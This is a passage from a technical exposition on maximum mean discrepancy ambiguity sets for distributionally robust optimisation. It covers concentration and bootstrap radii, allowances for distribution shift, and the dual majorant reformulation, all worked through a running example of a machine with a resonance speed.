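The first term covers the average error. The embedding of the data is an average of N bumps, one for each observation, and the expected value of each bump is μ_P. When one multiplies out the squared length of the error, the cross terms between different observations have an expected value of zero, because the observations are independent. What remains is

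E[MMD²] = v/N, with v = E[k(X, X)] − E[k(X, X′)],

where X and X′ are independent draws from P. The variance v is at most C, and the average of a distance is at most the square root of its average square, so the average distance is at most √(C/N).

The second term allows for samples whose error is larger than average. Each bump has a length of at most √C, so replacing one observation moves the embedding of the data by at most 2√C/N. McDiarmid's inequality bounds the probability that a quantity exceeds its mean by a given amount, when the quantity depends on many independent variables and no single one can change it much. The probability that the error exceeds its mean by t is at most exp(−Nt²/(2C)). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for t gives the second term.

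The Gaussian kernel has C = 1, so with δ = 0.05 the formula gives about 3.45/√N. The table compares this value with two other figures for the running example, where P = N(0, 1) and σ = 1. The last column is a large-sample approximation to the smallest radius that would give 95% coverage, meaning that the empirical distribution lies farther than this from P in only 5% of samples.

| Observations | Radius from the bound | Radius using the estimated variance | Smallest sufficient radius |
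|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.345 | 0.373 | 0.109 |
| 1,000 | 0.109 | 0.076 | 0.034 |
| 10,000 | 0.034 | 0.020 | 0.011 |

The bound is about three times as large as it needs to be. Staib and Jegelka used an earlier version, which also appears in the review by Muandet and colleagues. Its first term is twice as large, so it gives a radius of 0.445 for 100 observations. One can tighten the newer version if the kernel is never negative. Two bumps are then at most a right angle apart, so replacing an observation moves the embedding by at most √2·√C/N instead of 2√C/N, and the radius for 100 observations falls from 0.345 to 0.273.

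Another source of slack is that the bound uses C, which is 1, where the true variance v is only 0.42. Wolfer and Alquier (2022), in *Variance-Aware Estimation of Kernel Mean Embedding*, estimate v from the data. For the Gaussian kernel, their estimate v̂ is one minus the average similarity between different data points, and their radius is

√(2v̂·log(2/δ)/N) + (16/3)·log(2/δ)/N.

This bound is valid at every sample size, but its last term makes it larger than the simpler bound when there are few observations. In the running example, it is smaller only above about 140 observations. It helps most when the data are tightly clustered relative to the bandwidth, which makes v̂ small.

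Tolstikhin and colleagues show that, in general, no other choice of centre would make the error shrink faster than 1/√N. With a Gaussian kernel and 100 observations, for any method of estimating the embedding there is some distribution on which the error is at least about 0.024 with a probability of at least a quarter. The rate stays at 1/√N even if P has a perfectly smooth density. Wolfer and Alquier get a faster rate by widening the kernel as the sample grows, but they warn that the distance then becomes less informative, as it did at σ = 10 in the running example.

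Covering P is sufficient for the guarantee, but it can be more than a particular problem requires. The machine in the running example has one fixed loss and no decision to make. With 100 observations, the average loss has a standard error of about 0.15. If the sample average happens to equal the true average of 0.745, an ordinary 95% upper bound on the expected loss would be about 1.0, while the ball of radius 0.345 gives a bound of 0.745 + 10 × 0.345 ≈ 4.2. The second bound is 3.2 higher because it also covers every other loss in the RKHS, which is useful when there are many decisions to choose from but not here.

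### Why high-dimensional problems are still hard

The bound does not depend on the number of variables in ξ. The proof uses only the lengths of the bumps and the independence of the observations, and a Gaussian bump has length 1 whether ξ is a single speed or an image with a thousand pixels. Halving the radius takes four times as much data in any dimension, whereas halving a Wasserstein radius in ten dimensions can take about a thousand times as much.

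However, the radius is hard to interpret without other quantities, such as the RKHS norm of the loss, which multiplies the radius in the upper limit on the expected loss. If we extend the loss in the running example to d variables as a bump of height 10 and width 1 in every direction, its norm under a kernel of bandwidth 0.5 is 12 for d = 1 and about 620 for d = 20. With a bandwidth of 1, the norm is 10 for every d, but only because the loss then has exactly the same shape as the kernel.

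The other difficulty is that the same change in the distribution produces a smaller MMD in higher dimensions. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* finds that the MMD tends to zero as the dimension grows, even when the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions stays constant. A radius of 0.1 then admits distributions that differ from the data much more than those it admits in one dimension. The table shows how many observations the bound needs for the sampling radius to be smaller than the MMD produced by a shift of 0.5 in the mean. With fewer observations, the set can include the shifted distribution even if nobody considers it plausible.

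| Setting | MMD for a shift of 0.5 | Observations needed |
|---|---|---|
| One variable, σ = 1 | 0.217 | 260 |
| Twenty variables, σ = 6.3 | 0.06 | 3,300 |
| Twenty variables, σ = 1 | 0.001 | 9 million |

A wider kernel therefore helps a great deal, but its RKHS may not contain the loss. At σ = 6.3, the value from the median heuristic, the kernel is too wide for its RKHS to contain a bump of width 1, so this loss has no finite RKHS norm.

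Using several kernels at once may ease the problem. In the simulations reported in *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023), all the tests lost power as the dimension grew, but those that combined several kernels lost it much more slowly. Ambiguity sets that combine balls for several kernels, as described earlier, may benefit in the same way. Dividing δ among the balls is enough for all of them to contain P with probability 95%. With five kernels and 100 observations, this raises each radius from 0.345 to 0.403, a modest increase for a set that excludes more kinds of change.

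### The bootstrap radius

The concentration bound must hold for every distribution, including the least favourable. Nemmour, Kremer and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Distributionally Robust Nonlinear Chance-Constrained Optimization with Finite-Sample Guarantee*, propose to estimate the radius for the distribution at hand with a bootstrap. The idea is that a resample of the data differs from the data in much the same way as the data differ from P. The procedure is as follows:

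1. Compute the kernel value for every pair of data points and store the results in a matrix.
2. Draw N data points at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
3. Compute the squared MMD between this resample and the original data, using only entries of the stored matrix.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 1,000.
5. Sort the results and take the 95% quantile, which is the 950th of 1,000 values.
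6. Take the square root. This is the radius.

Their printed algorithm omits the last step, which is to take the square root. For 100 draws from a standard normal distribution they report a value of 0.013, but this is a squared distance, so the radius is √0.013 ≈ 0.114. A ball of radius 0.013 would almost never contain P, since the root-mean-square distance between the empirical distribution and P is about 0.065. The radius of 0.114 is a third of the 0.345 that the bound gives, and close to the smallest sufficient radius of 0.109. The bound would give a radius of 0.114 only with about 900 observations.

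Nemmour and colleagues also compared the two radii on a portfolio of three investments with a limit on risk. They solved the problem 16 times at each of several sample sizes and checked each solution on a million new draws. The solutions with no ambiguity set exceeded the limit at every sample size. With at least 100 observations, the solutions from both kinds of ball stayed within it, and the bootstrap gave higher returns because its ball was smaller. They present the bootstrap as an advantage over Wasserstein sets, for which they say it is unavailable, but this distinction is no longer clear because *On Over-Conservatism Under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (2026) also sets a Wasserstein radius by resampling.

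The smaller radius has a weaker guarantee. The concentration bound guarantees coverage of at least 1 − δ for every N. The bootstrap is only asymptotically valid, so its coverage approaches the chosen level as N grows but is not guaranteed at any particular N. Nemmour and colleagues prove a finite-sample guarantee for their method, but it requires a radius at least as large as the concentration bound, so it does not apply to their bootstrap.

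The difference is most serious for rare events. Suppose the machine runs at speed 0 on 99% of days and at the resonance, speed 3, on 1%. A record of 100 independent days has a 37% chance of containing no day at speed 3. Every resample is then identical to the record, so the bootstrap radius is zero and the certificate is 0.11, the loss at speed 0. The true expected loss is 0.21. Coverage is therefore at most 63%, although the user asked for 95%. The concentration bound still gives a radius of 0.345, and its coverage is at least 95%.

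The bootstrap is a sensible choice when data are plentiful and no rare outcome dominates the loss. If a rare failure is the main concern, the larger radius is safer. With more than a few hundred observations, the method of Wolfer and Alquier reduces that radius part of the way towards the bootstrap radius and remains valid in finite samples.

### Independent data from an unchanged source

All of these radii require independent observations. Suppose the machine's log contains 1,000 readings, but each speed appears ten times in a row because the speed changes slowly. The log then holds only 100 independent speeds, so the bound should give a radius of 0.345 instead of 0.109. The bootstrap radius would also be too small, at about 0.034, because the bootstrap resamples single readings as if they were independent. The ball would then miss P in most samples. Wolfer and Alquier note that similar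 bounds exist for dependent observations, with worse constants.

The theory also assumes that the user fixes the kernel in advance. Setting the bandwidth with the median heuristic violates this assumption if the heuristic uses the same data that define the centre of the ball. Choosing the bandwidth on a separate part of the data avoids the problem.

Applications can depart from the assumptions in less obvious ways. Rahaman, Kumari and Hota (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Safe Motion Planning with Contextual Information*, plan a vehicle's path around others whose movements are uncertain. They quote the concentration bound, call it conservative, and use the bootstrap in their simulations. But the bound does not cover their set, because it applies to an equally weighted average of independent observations. The centre of their set is a weighted average whose weights depend on the vehicle's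 planned path, and they searched for the training points that gave the best fit.

For distribution shift, the most important assumption is that future data come from the same P. In the running example, the ball of radius 0.345 from 100 observations contains Q in at least 95% of samples, although the radius was set only to cover sampling error. This protection disappears as data accumulate. With 10,000 observations, the radius is 0.034 and the expected loss anywhere in the ball is at most about 1.09. This certificate is tighter for P than the one from 100 observations, but it is wrong for Q, because the true expected loss at the new site is 1.48.

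Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They suggest that the theory of kernel tests can guide the choice of radius, but they note that guarantees for unperturbed data do not carry over directly to perturbed test distributions, and they leave the problem to future work. Their least-squares experiment used ten observations. With that many observations and a Gaussian kernel, the concentration bound would require a radius of 1.09 even without a shift.

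## Enlarging the radius to cover a distribution shift

With 10,000 observations, the ball in the running example no longer contained the target distribution Q, because its radius allowed only for sampling error. The remedy is to add a shift allowance Δ to the radius, where Δ should be at least the MMD between the source distribution P and Q.

### The rule

Write P̂ for the empirical distribution of the N observations. The MMD obeys the triangle inequality, so the direct distance from P̂ to Q is never longer than the route through P:

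MMD(P̂, Q) ≤ MMD(P̂, P) + MMD(P, Q).

By the concentration bound in the previous section, the first term on the right is at most ε_N with probability at least 1 − δ. If the second term is at most Δ, a ball around the data with radius

ε = ε_N + Δ

contains Q with the same probability. The expected loss under Q is then at most the worst-case risk over the ball, for every decision at once. This guarantee needs independent observations from P, a kernel fixed in advance, a support domain that contains every outcome possible under Q, and an allowance that really is at least MMD(P, Q).

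With 1,000 observations, the running example has ε_N = 0.109 and MMD(P, Q) = 0.217, so the radius must be their sum, 0.326. If the sample average loss equals the true average of 0.745, no distribution in the ball has an expected loss above 0.745 + 10 × 0.326 ≈ 4.0. The ball contains a mixture that puts 73% of its weight on P and 27% on the resonance, with an expected loss of about 3.3, so the worst-case risk lies between 3.3 and 4.0. The true expected loss under Q is 1.48.

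Some of this excess comes from the triangle inequality, which is exact only if the sampling error and the shift have the same direction in the RKHS. They are usually close to perpendicular, and in a typical sample the data are only about 0.218 from Q. The rest comes from distributions in the ball that are worse for the machine than Q, such as the mixture with 27% on the resonance.

*Generalization Bounds with Minimal Dependency on Hypothesis Class via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) uses the same radius to compare the robust decision with the best possible decision for Q, which nobody can identify without knowing Q. Call the robust decision θ̂ and the best one θ*. The argument has three steps:

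1. The expected loss of θ̂ under Q is at most its worst-case risk, because Q is in the ball.
2. The worst-case risk of θ̂ is at most that of θ*, because θ̂ minimises the worst-case risk.
3. Any distribution in the ball is within 2ε of Q, so the worst-case risk of θ* exceeds its expected loss under Q by at most 2ε times the RKHS norm of its loss.

The robust decision is therefore worse than the best one by at most 2ε‖ℓ(θ*, ·)‖. This bound depends only on the norm of the best decision's loss, so it holds however irregular the other decisions' losses are. It is still weak in practice. For a loss with norm 10 and a radius of 0.326, it allows a gap of 6.5. More data reduces ε_N but not Δ, so even with unlimited data the bound would allow a gap of 4.3.

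### Why source data cannot set the allowance

The records from the old site would look the same whatever happened at the new one, so no calculation on them can show that Δ is large enough. The 95% in the guarantee is the probability that the ball covers the sampling error, and it does not account for the chance that Δ is too small.

If the speed at the new site followed N(3, 1) instead of N(0.5, 1), the distance from P would be 0.95 and the expected loss would be 7.1. The designer would still have the same 1,000 observations, radius of 0.326 and certificate of at most 4.0.

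A small error in Δ does less harm. If the true distance D is larger than Δ, the expected loss under Q can exceed the certificate by at most (D − Δ) times the RKHS norm of the loss. This is because some mixture of Q and the empirical distribution lies on the edge of the ball, where the certificate still covers it, and is at most D − Δ from Q. For example, if the mean speed rises by 0.6 instead of 0.5, the distance is 0.259 instead of 0.217, so the expected loss can exceed the certificate by at most 0.42.

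The amount added to the radius to cover a shift has to be based on information from outside the source data, such as a limit on how many outcomes change or how far they move, a sample from the target distribution, or experience with earlier shifts.

### A limit on how much of the data changes

Suppose that at most a fraction η of the outcomes at the new site are replaced by other outcomes, with no restriction on what the new ones are. The embedding of Q then differs from that of P by η times the difference between two embeddings, one for the outcomes that arrived and one for those that left. If k(x, x) ≤ κ², each embedding has a length of at most κ, so

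Δ = 2κη

is large enough. For a kernel with κ = 1, *Estimation of copulas via Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2020) states this bound as twice the share of contaminated data. If the kernel is also never negative and k(x, x) = 1, as for the Gaussian kernel, no two embeddings are more than √2 apart, and Δ = √2·η is enough.

In the running example, replacing 19.7% of P's mass turns it into Q. A designer who allowed for 20% would set Δ = 0.40 with the first formula and 0.283 with the second. Both values cover the true distance of 0.217.

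Outcomes may be removed as well as added, which matters here. In Huber's model, Q consists of a share 1 − η of P plus a share η of anything else, so every kind of outcome keeps at least 1 − η of its old probability. N(0.5, 1) does not fit this model for any η below 1, because speeds far enough below zero keep less than that share. The allowance covers both Huber's model and the adversarial model, in which someone chooses which observations to replace. *Finite sample properties of parametric MMD estimation* (Chérief-Abdellatif and Alquier, 2019) treats both models.

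The distance is symmetric, so the allowance also covers errors in the training data when the target is clean. Chérief-Abdellatif and Alquier prove that contamination changes the MMD between the data's distribution and any model by at most twice the contaminated share. They also note that sampling error still determines how fast the estimate improves if the number of outliers grows no faster than √N. In the running example with 1,000 observations, √2·η reaches the sampling radius of 0.109 at about 77 bad readings.

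For models fitted by MMD to data with missing values, *Parametric MMD Estimation with Missing Values* (2025) bounds the squared error by the squared share of outliers times a factor that grows when some patterns of missing values are rare. The bound also has a further term, which can dominate if the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself.

Enlarging the radius requires a value for η, which is usually a guess. The enlarged ball can also be more conservative than necessary. If the only concern is that 10% of the new speeds will be arbitrary while the rest follow P, Huber's set is smaller than a ball. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* gives the worst-case risk over Huber's set as a weighted average of the mean loss and the largest loss, which here is 0.9 × 0.745 + 0.1 × 10 ≈ 1.67. The ball around P with Δ = 0.141 has a worst-case risk of at least 1.84, even without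 sampling error.

### A limit on how far outcomes move

In other cases every outcome may change, but only slightly. A sensor may drift by at most half a unit, or an attacker may be able to alter each pixel of an image only a little. If an outcome moves from x to y, its bump moves a distance of √(2k(x, x) − 2k(x, y)), provided that k(x, x) is the same everywhere. For the Gaussian kernel, if no outcome moves by more than d, the embedding of the whole distribution moves by at most

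Δ = √(2 − 2·exp(−d²/(2σ²))).

The formula also works if d only limits the average displacement, because the right-hand side is a concave function of d.

In the running example, adding 0.5 to every speed turns P into Q. With d = 0.5 and σ = 1, the formula gives Δ = 0.485, more than twice the true distance of 0.217. The value is too large because the formula adds the bumps' movements as if they all had the same direction in the RKHS, while bumps at −2 and 2 change the embedding in different places, so their movements only partly add up. The formula is exact if all the mass starts at a single point, and it becomes looser as the distribution spreads out.

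With many variables, the allowance depends heavily on the bandwidth. In a 28 × 28 pixel image, changing every pixel by 0.1 moves the image by 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. For σ = 1, Δ is then 1.40, almost the largest possible distance, so the ball would hold nearly every distribution. For σ = 10, Δ is only 0.28, but the kernel is also less sensitive to other changes.

Putting the limit on movement directly into the problem avoids the conversion to MMD. *Adversarially Robust Kernel Smoothing* (Zhu, Kouridi and colleagues, 2022) lets an imaginary opponent move each data point anywhere, but discounts the resulting loss by multiplying it by a kernel value that falls as the point moves farther. The certificate covers every target whose average transport cost from P is at most ρ. It is the sum of the logarithm of the average discounted loss, ρ/σ, and a sampling term.

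This certificate bounds the expected logarithm of the loss, which can be far below the logarithm of the expected loss. In the running example, if the cost is half the squared distance, σ = 1 and sampling error is ignored, the certificate corresponds to a loss of about 2.1. This is a bound on the geometric mean of the loss under Q, which is only 0.27, rather than on the expected loss, which is 1.48. A rare, very large loss barely raises the geometric mean, so this kind of certificate is a poor substitute when such losses are the main concern.

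### A sample from the target

If the new site has already recorded M speeds, one can measure the shift. Write Q̂ for the empirical distribution of these speeds. The triangle inequality gives

MMD(P̂, Q) ≤ MMD(P̂, Q̂) + MMD(Q̂, Q).

One can compute the first term on the right, and the concentration bound limits the second to ε_M, the sampling radius for M observations. The first term plus ε_M is therefore a sufficient radius for the ball around the source data. The radius need not include ε_N, because the first term is already a distance from the source data.

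With M = 200, ε_M is about 0.244, which is larger than the shift. The measured distance would typically be about 0.223, so the radius would be 0.467 instead of 0.326. The sample is still large enough to detect the shift, since without one the two samples would be only about 0.05 apart. Detecting a shift takes far less data than finding an upper bound on its size that holds for every distribution. A bootstrap would reduce the allowance for sampling error from 0.244 to about 0.08, but would give only the weaker guarantee described in the previous section.

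Once there is a target sample, however, the ball could be centred on it instead. A ball of radius ε_M around Q̂ contains Q with probability 1 − δ, and it lies entirely inside the ball of radius MMD(P̂, Q̂) + ε_M around the source data. So if the target sample is the only information about the shift and the loss depends only on the recorded outcomes, a ball around the source data has no advantage.

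The source data are the better centre when outside knowledge limits the shift and the target sample is small enough that ε_N + Δ < ε_M. With 1,000 source observations and a reliable allowance of Δ = 0.217, the source ball has a radius of 0.326. A ball around the target sample is smaller once M exceeds about 112. One can also keep only the distributions in both balls, after dividing δ between them.

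Supervised learning gives another reason to stay with the source data. The loss depends on both an input and its correct answer, but a target sample often contains only inputs. An unlabelled sample can show how the inputs have shifted, but on its own it cannot be the centre of a set of distributions over inputs and answers. A target sample also describes the site only at the time of recording, so if the speeds continue to drift, the radius of the ball around Q̂ must also allow for that further shift.

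### Earlier shifts and stated margins

When there are no target data, the differences between earlier sites or periods may indicate how large a shift to expect. Suppose the machine has run at four other sites, with mean speeds of −0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and the same standard deviation of 1. The last is farthest from P, at an MMD of 0.174, but an allowance of that size would miss Q. An allowance of 0.301, the largest distance between any two of the four sites, would cover Q.

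Neither choice is safe merely because it comes from data. Even if the new site is a random draw from the same population as the other four, there is a one in five chance that it will be farther from P than any of them. One can estimate the size of the set statistically from many earlier distributions, but four give only a rough guide. If the new site was chosen because it is unlike the old ones, this reasoning does not apply. Distances measured from small samples are also too large on average. With 100 readings per site, two sites with identical distributions would appear to be about 0.09 apart.

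One can also assume a margin. Kirschner, Bogunovic and colleagues (2020) do this in *Distributionally Robust Bayesian Optimization*. Bayesian optimisation searches for a good design when each trial is expensive and its result is noisy. Here the result also depends on a context the designer does not control, such as the weather. In each round, the method receives a reference distribution for the context and a margin, the radius of an MMD ball around the reference. The theory assumes that the true distribution is inside the ball and does not explain how to find the margin.

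In their synthetic tests, Kirschner and colleagues set the margin to the exact MMD between the reference distribution and the true one. This tests the optimiser fairly, but nobody could do it in practice. Their other test used hourly wind-power records from 2013 and 2014 to decide how much energy to promise for the next hour, with the last 48 hours of records as the reference distribution. Each unit promised and delivered earned 1, each unpromised unit earned 0.1, and each unit promised but not delivered cost 5. Planning for the worst single outcome was too cautious to earn much, while planning for the average under the reference did not account for changes after the 48-hour window.

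They also bound the regret, which is the total shortfall compared with the best robust decision in each round. The bound includes a term proportional to the sum of the margins. If the margins cover only sampling error, they shrink as data accumulate, and the term grows like √T over T rounds. With a fixed allowance for shift, it grows in proportion to T. The term arises because the true distribution may produce only one context, in which case the learner never finds out how its designs perform in the others. It disappears if the learner can try out any context in a simulator.

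### How much probability a radius lets move

An MMD of 0.326 means little to most people who have to approve a decision. A more useful reading is the amount of probability that the radius lets move. Take a fraction t of the centre's mass and put it anywhere in the support domain. For a nonnegative kernel with k(x, x) = 1, the resulting distribution is at most √2·t from the centre. A ball of radius ε therefore lets at least a fraction

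t = ε/√2

of the mass move anywhere. At a radius of 0.326 this is about 23%. The question for the engineer becomes whether the machine could plausibly spend 23% of its time at the worst possible speed. If the answer is clearly no, the ball includes implausible distributions, even though a radius of this size may be necessary to reach Q.

The fraction t also gives a lower bound on the worst-case risk without requiring an RKHS norm. The bound is (1 − t) times the average loss at the centre plus t times the largest loss on the support domain, which is about 2.9 for the radius of 0.326. More mass can move if it travels a shorter distance. Moving mass by 0.5 adds at most 0.485 per unit of mass to the kernel distance from the centre, so at least 67% of the mass can move that far in any direction.

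The table compares the different ways of setting the radius under this interpretation, given 1,000 source observations. The upper limit is the average loss at the centre plus ten times the radius, assuming that each sample average equals the true average.

| Basis for the radius | Radius | Mass that can move anywhere | Upper limit on the expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact MMD between P and Q | 0.326 | 23% | 4.0 |
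| At most 20% of outcomes replaced | 0.392 | 28% | 4.7 |
| Largest distance between two earlier sites | 0.410 | 29% | 4.8 |
| Distance to 200 target observations | 0.467 | 33% | 5.4 |
| Displacement of at most 0.5 | 0.594 | 42% | 6.7 |
| Ball centred on 200 target observations | 0.244 | 17% | 3.9 |

It can be easier to start from a tolerable loss and calculate how large a shift it allows. Suppose the owner can tolerate an expected loss of 3. With 1,000 observations, the upper limit stays below 3 as long as Δ is at most about 0.117, which corresponds to replacing 8% of the outcomes or raising the mean speed by about 0.27. The owner can then judge whether a larger shift is likely, instead of naming the largest possible one. The decision still depends on the unverified assumption that Δ stays within this limit. Only experiments on particular problems can show how much a larger radius worsens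 performance when no shift occurs.

### Measuring the change in risk directly: TRACE

A distance between inputs can also be used to predict how much a model's performance will change, without an ambiguity set. *TRACE* (Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) considers a hospital that updates a medical imaging model with data from another hospital's scanners. The new model must not perform worse on the first hospital's patients. The paper bounds the change in expected loss on the original data by the sum of the two models' generalisation errors, the difference between the models' outputs, and a penalty for the shift in inputs.

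One version of the penalty uses the MMD. Let φ(x) be the model's average loss on inputs equal to x. In a covariate shift, φ stays the same, so the difference between the model's expected losses on old and new inputs is at most

‖φ‖ · MMD(old inputs, new inputs).

This is the inequality from the first section, with φ as the loss. Averaging over the labels removes them from the comparison, so an unlabelled target sample is enough to estimate the distance.

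The norm of φ still has to come from labelled data. Anjidani and colleagues estimate it by fitting a smooth function to the observed losses with kernel ridge regression, which penalises functions with a large RKHS norm. They call the result a "principled scale calibrator" rather than a certified upper bound, with good reason. If the loss is an exact function of the input, the true φ fits perfectly, so the regression will choose a different function only if its norm is smaller. The estimate can then easily be too low but not too high, so the stated probability for the computed bound holds only if the estimated norm is large enough.

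By default, the main experiments measure the shift with optimal transport, the family of distances that includes the Wasserstein distance, so they do not test the MMD version. In one of them, the researchers took a model trained on photographs and trained it further on sketches to make 20 candidate replacements. Their score ranked the candidates by their harm on photographs with a correlation of 0.94, and at one threshold it separated harmful from harmless updates perfectly. A simple baseline that used the model's confidence scored 0.98 out of 1 on the same separation. All 20 candidates learned from sketches, so the distance between the inputs was probably similar for each, in which case the ranking depended mostly on the models.

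Another experiment did use the MMD, to choose which paintings to label when adapting a model from photographs to paintings. Increasing the number of labelled paintings from 50 to 250 reduced the MMD from 0.177 to 0.098, but the change in loss on photographs rose from 3.35 to 4.48. Anjidani and colleagues attribute this to instability in the retrained model, whose outputs had changed much more. When paintings were selected by Wasserstein distance instead, the change in loss fell from 5.82 to 5.11, though it was larger than with the MMD at both sample sizes. The experiment shows that bringing the inputs closer together is not enough to keep a model's performance stable, but it does not favour either distance.

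### Shifts that the allowance misses

An allowance calculated from inputs alone cannot cover a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. Suppose the new site has the same distribution of speeds as the old one, but a different foundation moves the resonance from 3 to 2. The MMD between the two speed distributions is zero, but the expected loss rises from 0.745 to 2.60. With 10,000 observations and Δ = 0, the certificate would be at most 1.09, which is below the new expected loss. Anjidani and colleagues also offer no formal guarantee when the relation between inputs and labels changes.

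The ball can cover such a change if it contains distributions over pairs of inputs and answers, with a kernel that compares both. If the answer changes in at most 10% of cases, the contamination formula gives Δ = 0.141 for the pairs. Measuring the shift instead requires labelled data from the target.

The target distribution may also depend on the decision. If the designer fits a damper and the operators trust it enough to run the machine 1.5 units faster, the target distribution is 0.60 from P, well beyond an allowance of 0.217 based on sites without dampers. Senders of junk mail also change their behaviour in response to a new filter, and we can't tell from old mail what they will try next.

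The rule still holds under such a response as long as Q stays in the ball whichever decision the designer chooses. The general setting of Kirschner and colleagues allows the distribution to depend on the action in any way that keeps it within the stated margin. The allowance must then cover the largest response to any decision under consideration. Past shifts and target samples collected before the change are weak evidence of how large that response could be, because they arose under other decisions.

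## Solving the worst-case problem

In the running example, with 1,000 observations and a radius of 0.326, the limits of 3.3 and 4.0 on the worst-case risk can be found without solving the inner problem. Finding the maximum takes more work, and some shortcuts that make it practical to compute also invalidate the certificate.

Below, ℓ is the loss for a fixed decision. In the running example, ℓ(ξ) = 10·exp(−(ξ − 3)²/2). The letter f now denotes a function that the method has to find.

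### From distributions to functions

The inner problem is

maximise over R:  E_R[ℓ],  subject to MMD(R, P̂) ≤ ε.

The worst-case problem is hard to solve directly, even though the expected loss is linear in R and the ball is convex, which would normally make it easy. The difficulty is that the unknown R is a probability distribution, which can spread its mass over infinitely many outcomes. Approximating R on a grid with 100 values per variable takes 100 weights for one variable and 10²⁰ for ten. In slides on their work, Zhu and colleagues label the problem "not solvable as it is".

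Zhu and colleagues replace the search for a distribution with a search for a function. Suppose that a constant f₀ and a function f in the RKHS satisfy

ℓ(ξ) ≤ f₀ + f(ξ) for every ξ in the support domain.

The function f₀ + f is then a majorant of the loss, meaning that it is nowhere below it. Every such majorant gives an upper bound on the expected loss under any distribution R in the ball:

1. Averaging both sides over R gives E_R[ℓ] ≤ f₀ + E_R[f].
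2. By the inequality in the first section, E_R[f] exceeds the average of f over the data by at most ‖f‖·MMD(R, P̂), and hence by at most ε‖f‖.

Together, the steps give

E_R[ℓ] ≤ f₀ + (1/N)·(f(ξ₁) + … + f(ξ_N)) + ε‖f‖.

The right-hand side no longer depends on R, so it bounds the worst-case risk. The dual problem is to minimise this bound over f₀ and f, subject to the majorant condition. Minimising over θ, f₀ and f together also finds the best decision, and turns the original min-max problem into a single minimisation. If the loss is convex in θ, this problem is convex.

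### Why the bound is exact

So far the argument shows only that the dual minimum is at least as large as the worst-case risk. Zhu and colleagues prove that the two are equal. They start from the Lagrangian, which moves the constraints of a problem into its objective and charges a price for breaking them. One constraint is that R has a total mass of 1, and its price is the number f₀. The other is that the embedding of R equals some point μ in the ball. This is an equation between two functions, so its price is itself a function, f. The Lagrangian is

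∫(ℓ − f₀ − f) dR + f₀ + ⟨f, μ⟩,

where R can now be any nonnegative measure. If ℓ is above f₀ + f at some point, piling more and more mass on that point makes the expression infinite. Otherwise the integral is at most zero, and R = 0 attains that value. This is the source of the majorant condition. The largest value of ⟨f, μ⟩ over the ball is the average of f over the data plus ε‖f‖, which completes the dual objective.

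The proof of equality is geometric. Let t be the worst-case risk. Each nonnegative measure gives a point consisting of its total mass, its embedding and its integral of the loss, and these points form a convex cone. A second convex set contains the points with mass 1, an embedding in the ball and an expected loss slightly above t. The two sets cannot meet, because no distribution in the ball has an expected loss above t, so a hyperplane separates them. After rescaling, the hyperplane's coefficients are an f₀ and an f that satisfy the majorant condition and give a bound only slightly above t. The margin can be made arbitrarily small, although in some problems closing it may take a sequence of functions rather than a single one.

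The theorem requires a closed and bounded support domain and a closed convex set of allowed embeddings. The loss must be upper semicontinuous, so it may jump as long as it takes the higher value at the jump. Zhu and colleagues also require the ambiguity set to have a nonempty relative interior, but they note that the result holds when only one embedding is allowed. The loss does not have to be convex or belong to the RKHS, and the user does not have to know how steep it is.

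For other convex sets, only the last two terms of the bound change. With the polytope of reweighted data points, they become the largest value of f over the data points. With balls for several kernels at once, f becomes a sum of functions, one from each RKHS, each with its own norm penalty.

### Where the majorant touches the loss

If R* is a worst-case distribution and f₀ + f is an optimal majorant, both steps hold with equality. The first equality means that the majorant equals the loss wherever R* has mass. The second means that f points from the embedding of the data towards that of R*, so f/‖f‖ is the witness function for the two distributions.

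This suggests finding good majorants by guessing a bad distribution and using its witness function. For the running example, treat the empirical distribution of the 1,000 observations as equal to P. Let R have 31% of its mass at the speed 2.85 and the rest distributed as N(0, 0.5), which is narrower than P. The MMD between R and P is 0.326, so R is in the ball, and its expected loss is 3.38. Placing the mass at 2.85 instead of at the resonance lowers the loss there only from 10 to 9.89 and keeps R closer to P. The table compares the majorant from this guess with two simpler ones.

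| f₀ | f | Average of f | ε‖f‖ | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Zero | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 0 | The loss itself | 0.75 | 3.26 | 4.0 |
| 3.63 | 24.2·(μ_R − μ_P) | −2.77 | 2.57 | 3.43 |

The worst-case risk is therefore between 3.38 and 3.43. The third majorant is at most 0.15 above the loss at speeds between −1.2 and 3, where R has 97% of its mass, and 2.5 above it at −3, where R has almost no mass.

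### Checking only the data points

The majorant condition must hold at every outcome in the support domain, which usually contains infinitely many. Optimisation researchers call this a semi-infinite constraint. Enforcing it only at the data points, where the loss is easy to compute, does not guarantee that it holds elsewhere.

Zhu and colleagues give a counterexample with a single observation, at 0. The kernel is Gaussian with σ = √2, so k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)²/4), and the radius is √(2 − 2/e) ≈ 1.124. The loss is

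ℓ(θ, ξ) = max(|θ + ξ| − 1, 0),

so there is no cost while θ + ξ stays between −1 and 1. At the data point, the majorant condition is max(|θ| − 1, 0) ≤ f₀ + f(0). Setting θ, f₀ and f to zero satisfies it, and the computed worst-case risk is 0.

A distribution with half its mass at 0 and half at 2 is inside the ball, because its distance from the data is half of √(2 − 2/e), which is half the radius. The loss at 2 is 1, so the expected loss is 1/2, although the computed bound was 0. The expected loss can even reach 1, because the radius equals the distance between point masses at 0 and 2, so all the mass can move to 2.

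The shortcut fails because enforcing the condition on a finite set of points gives the worst case only over distributions on those points. If the points are the data, these distributions are reweightings of the data, and with a single data point the only one is the data itself. Staib and Jegelka study this restricted problem and acknowledge that it can no longer guarantee performance on new data. The shortcut therefore does not produce a certificate, but it can be a useful heuristic. In an experiment by Zhu and colleagues, enforcing the condition only at the data points made decisions somewhat more robust than average-case optimisation did.

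### More points and fewer bumps

The obvious remedy is to enforce the condition at M additional points. Zhu and colleagues prove that f then needs only one kernel function centred at each of the N data points and M additional points, so the problem has N + M coefficients plus f₀ and θ. If the loss is convex, standard solvers can handle problems of moderate size.

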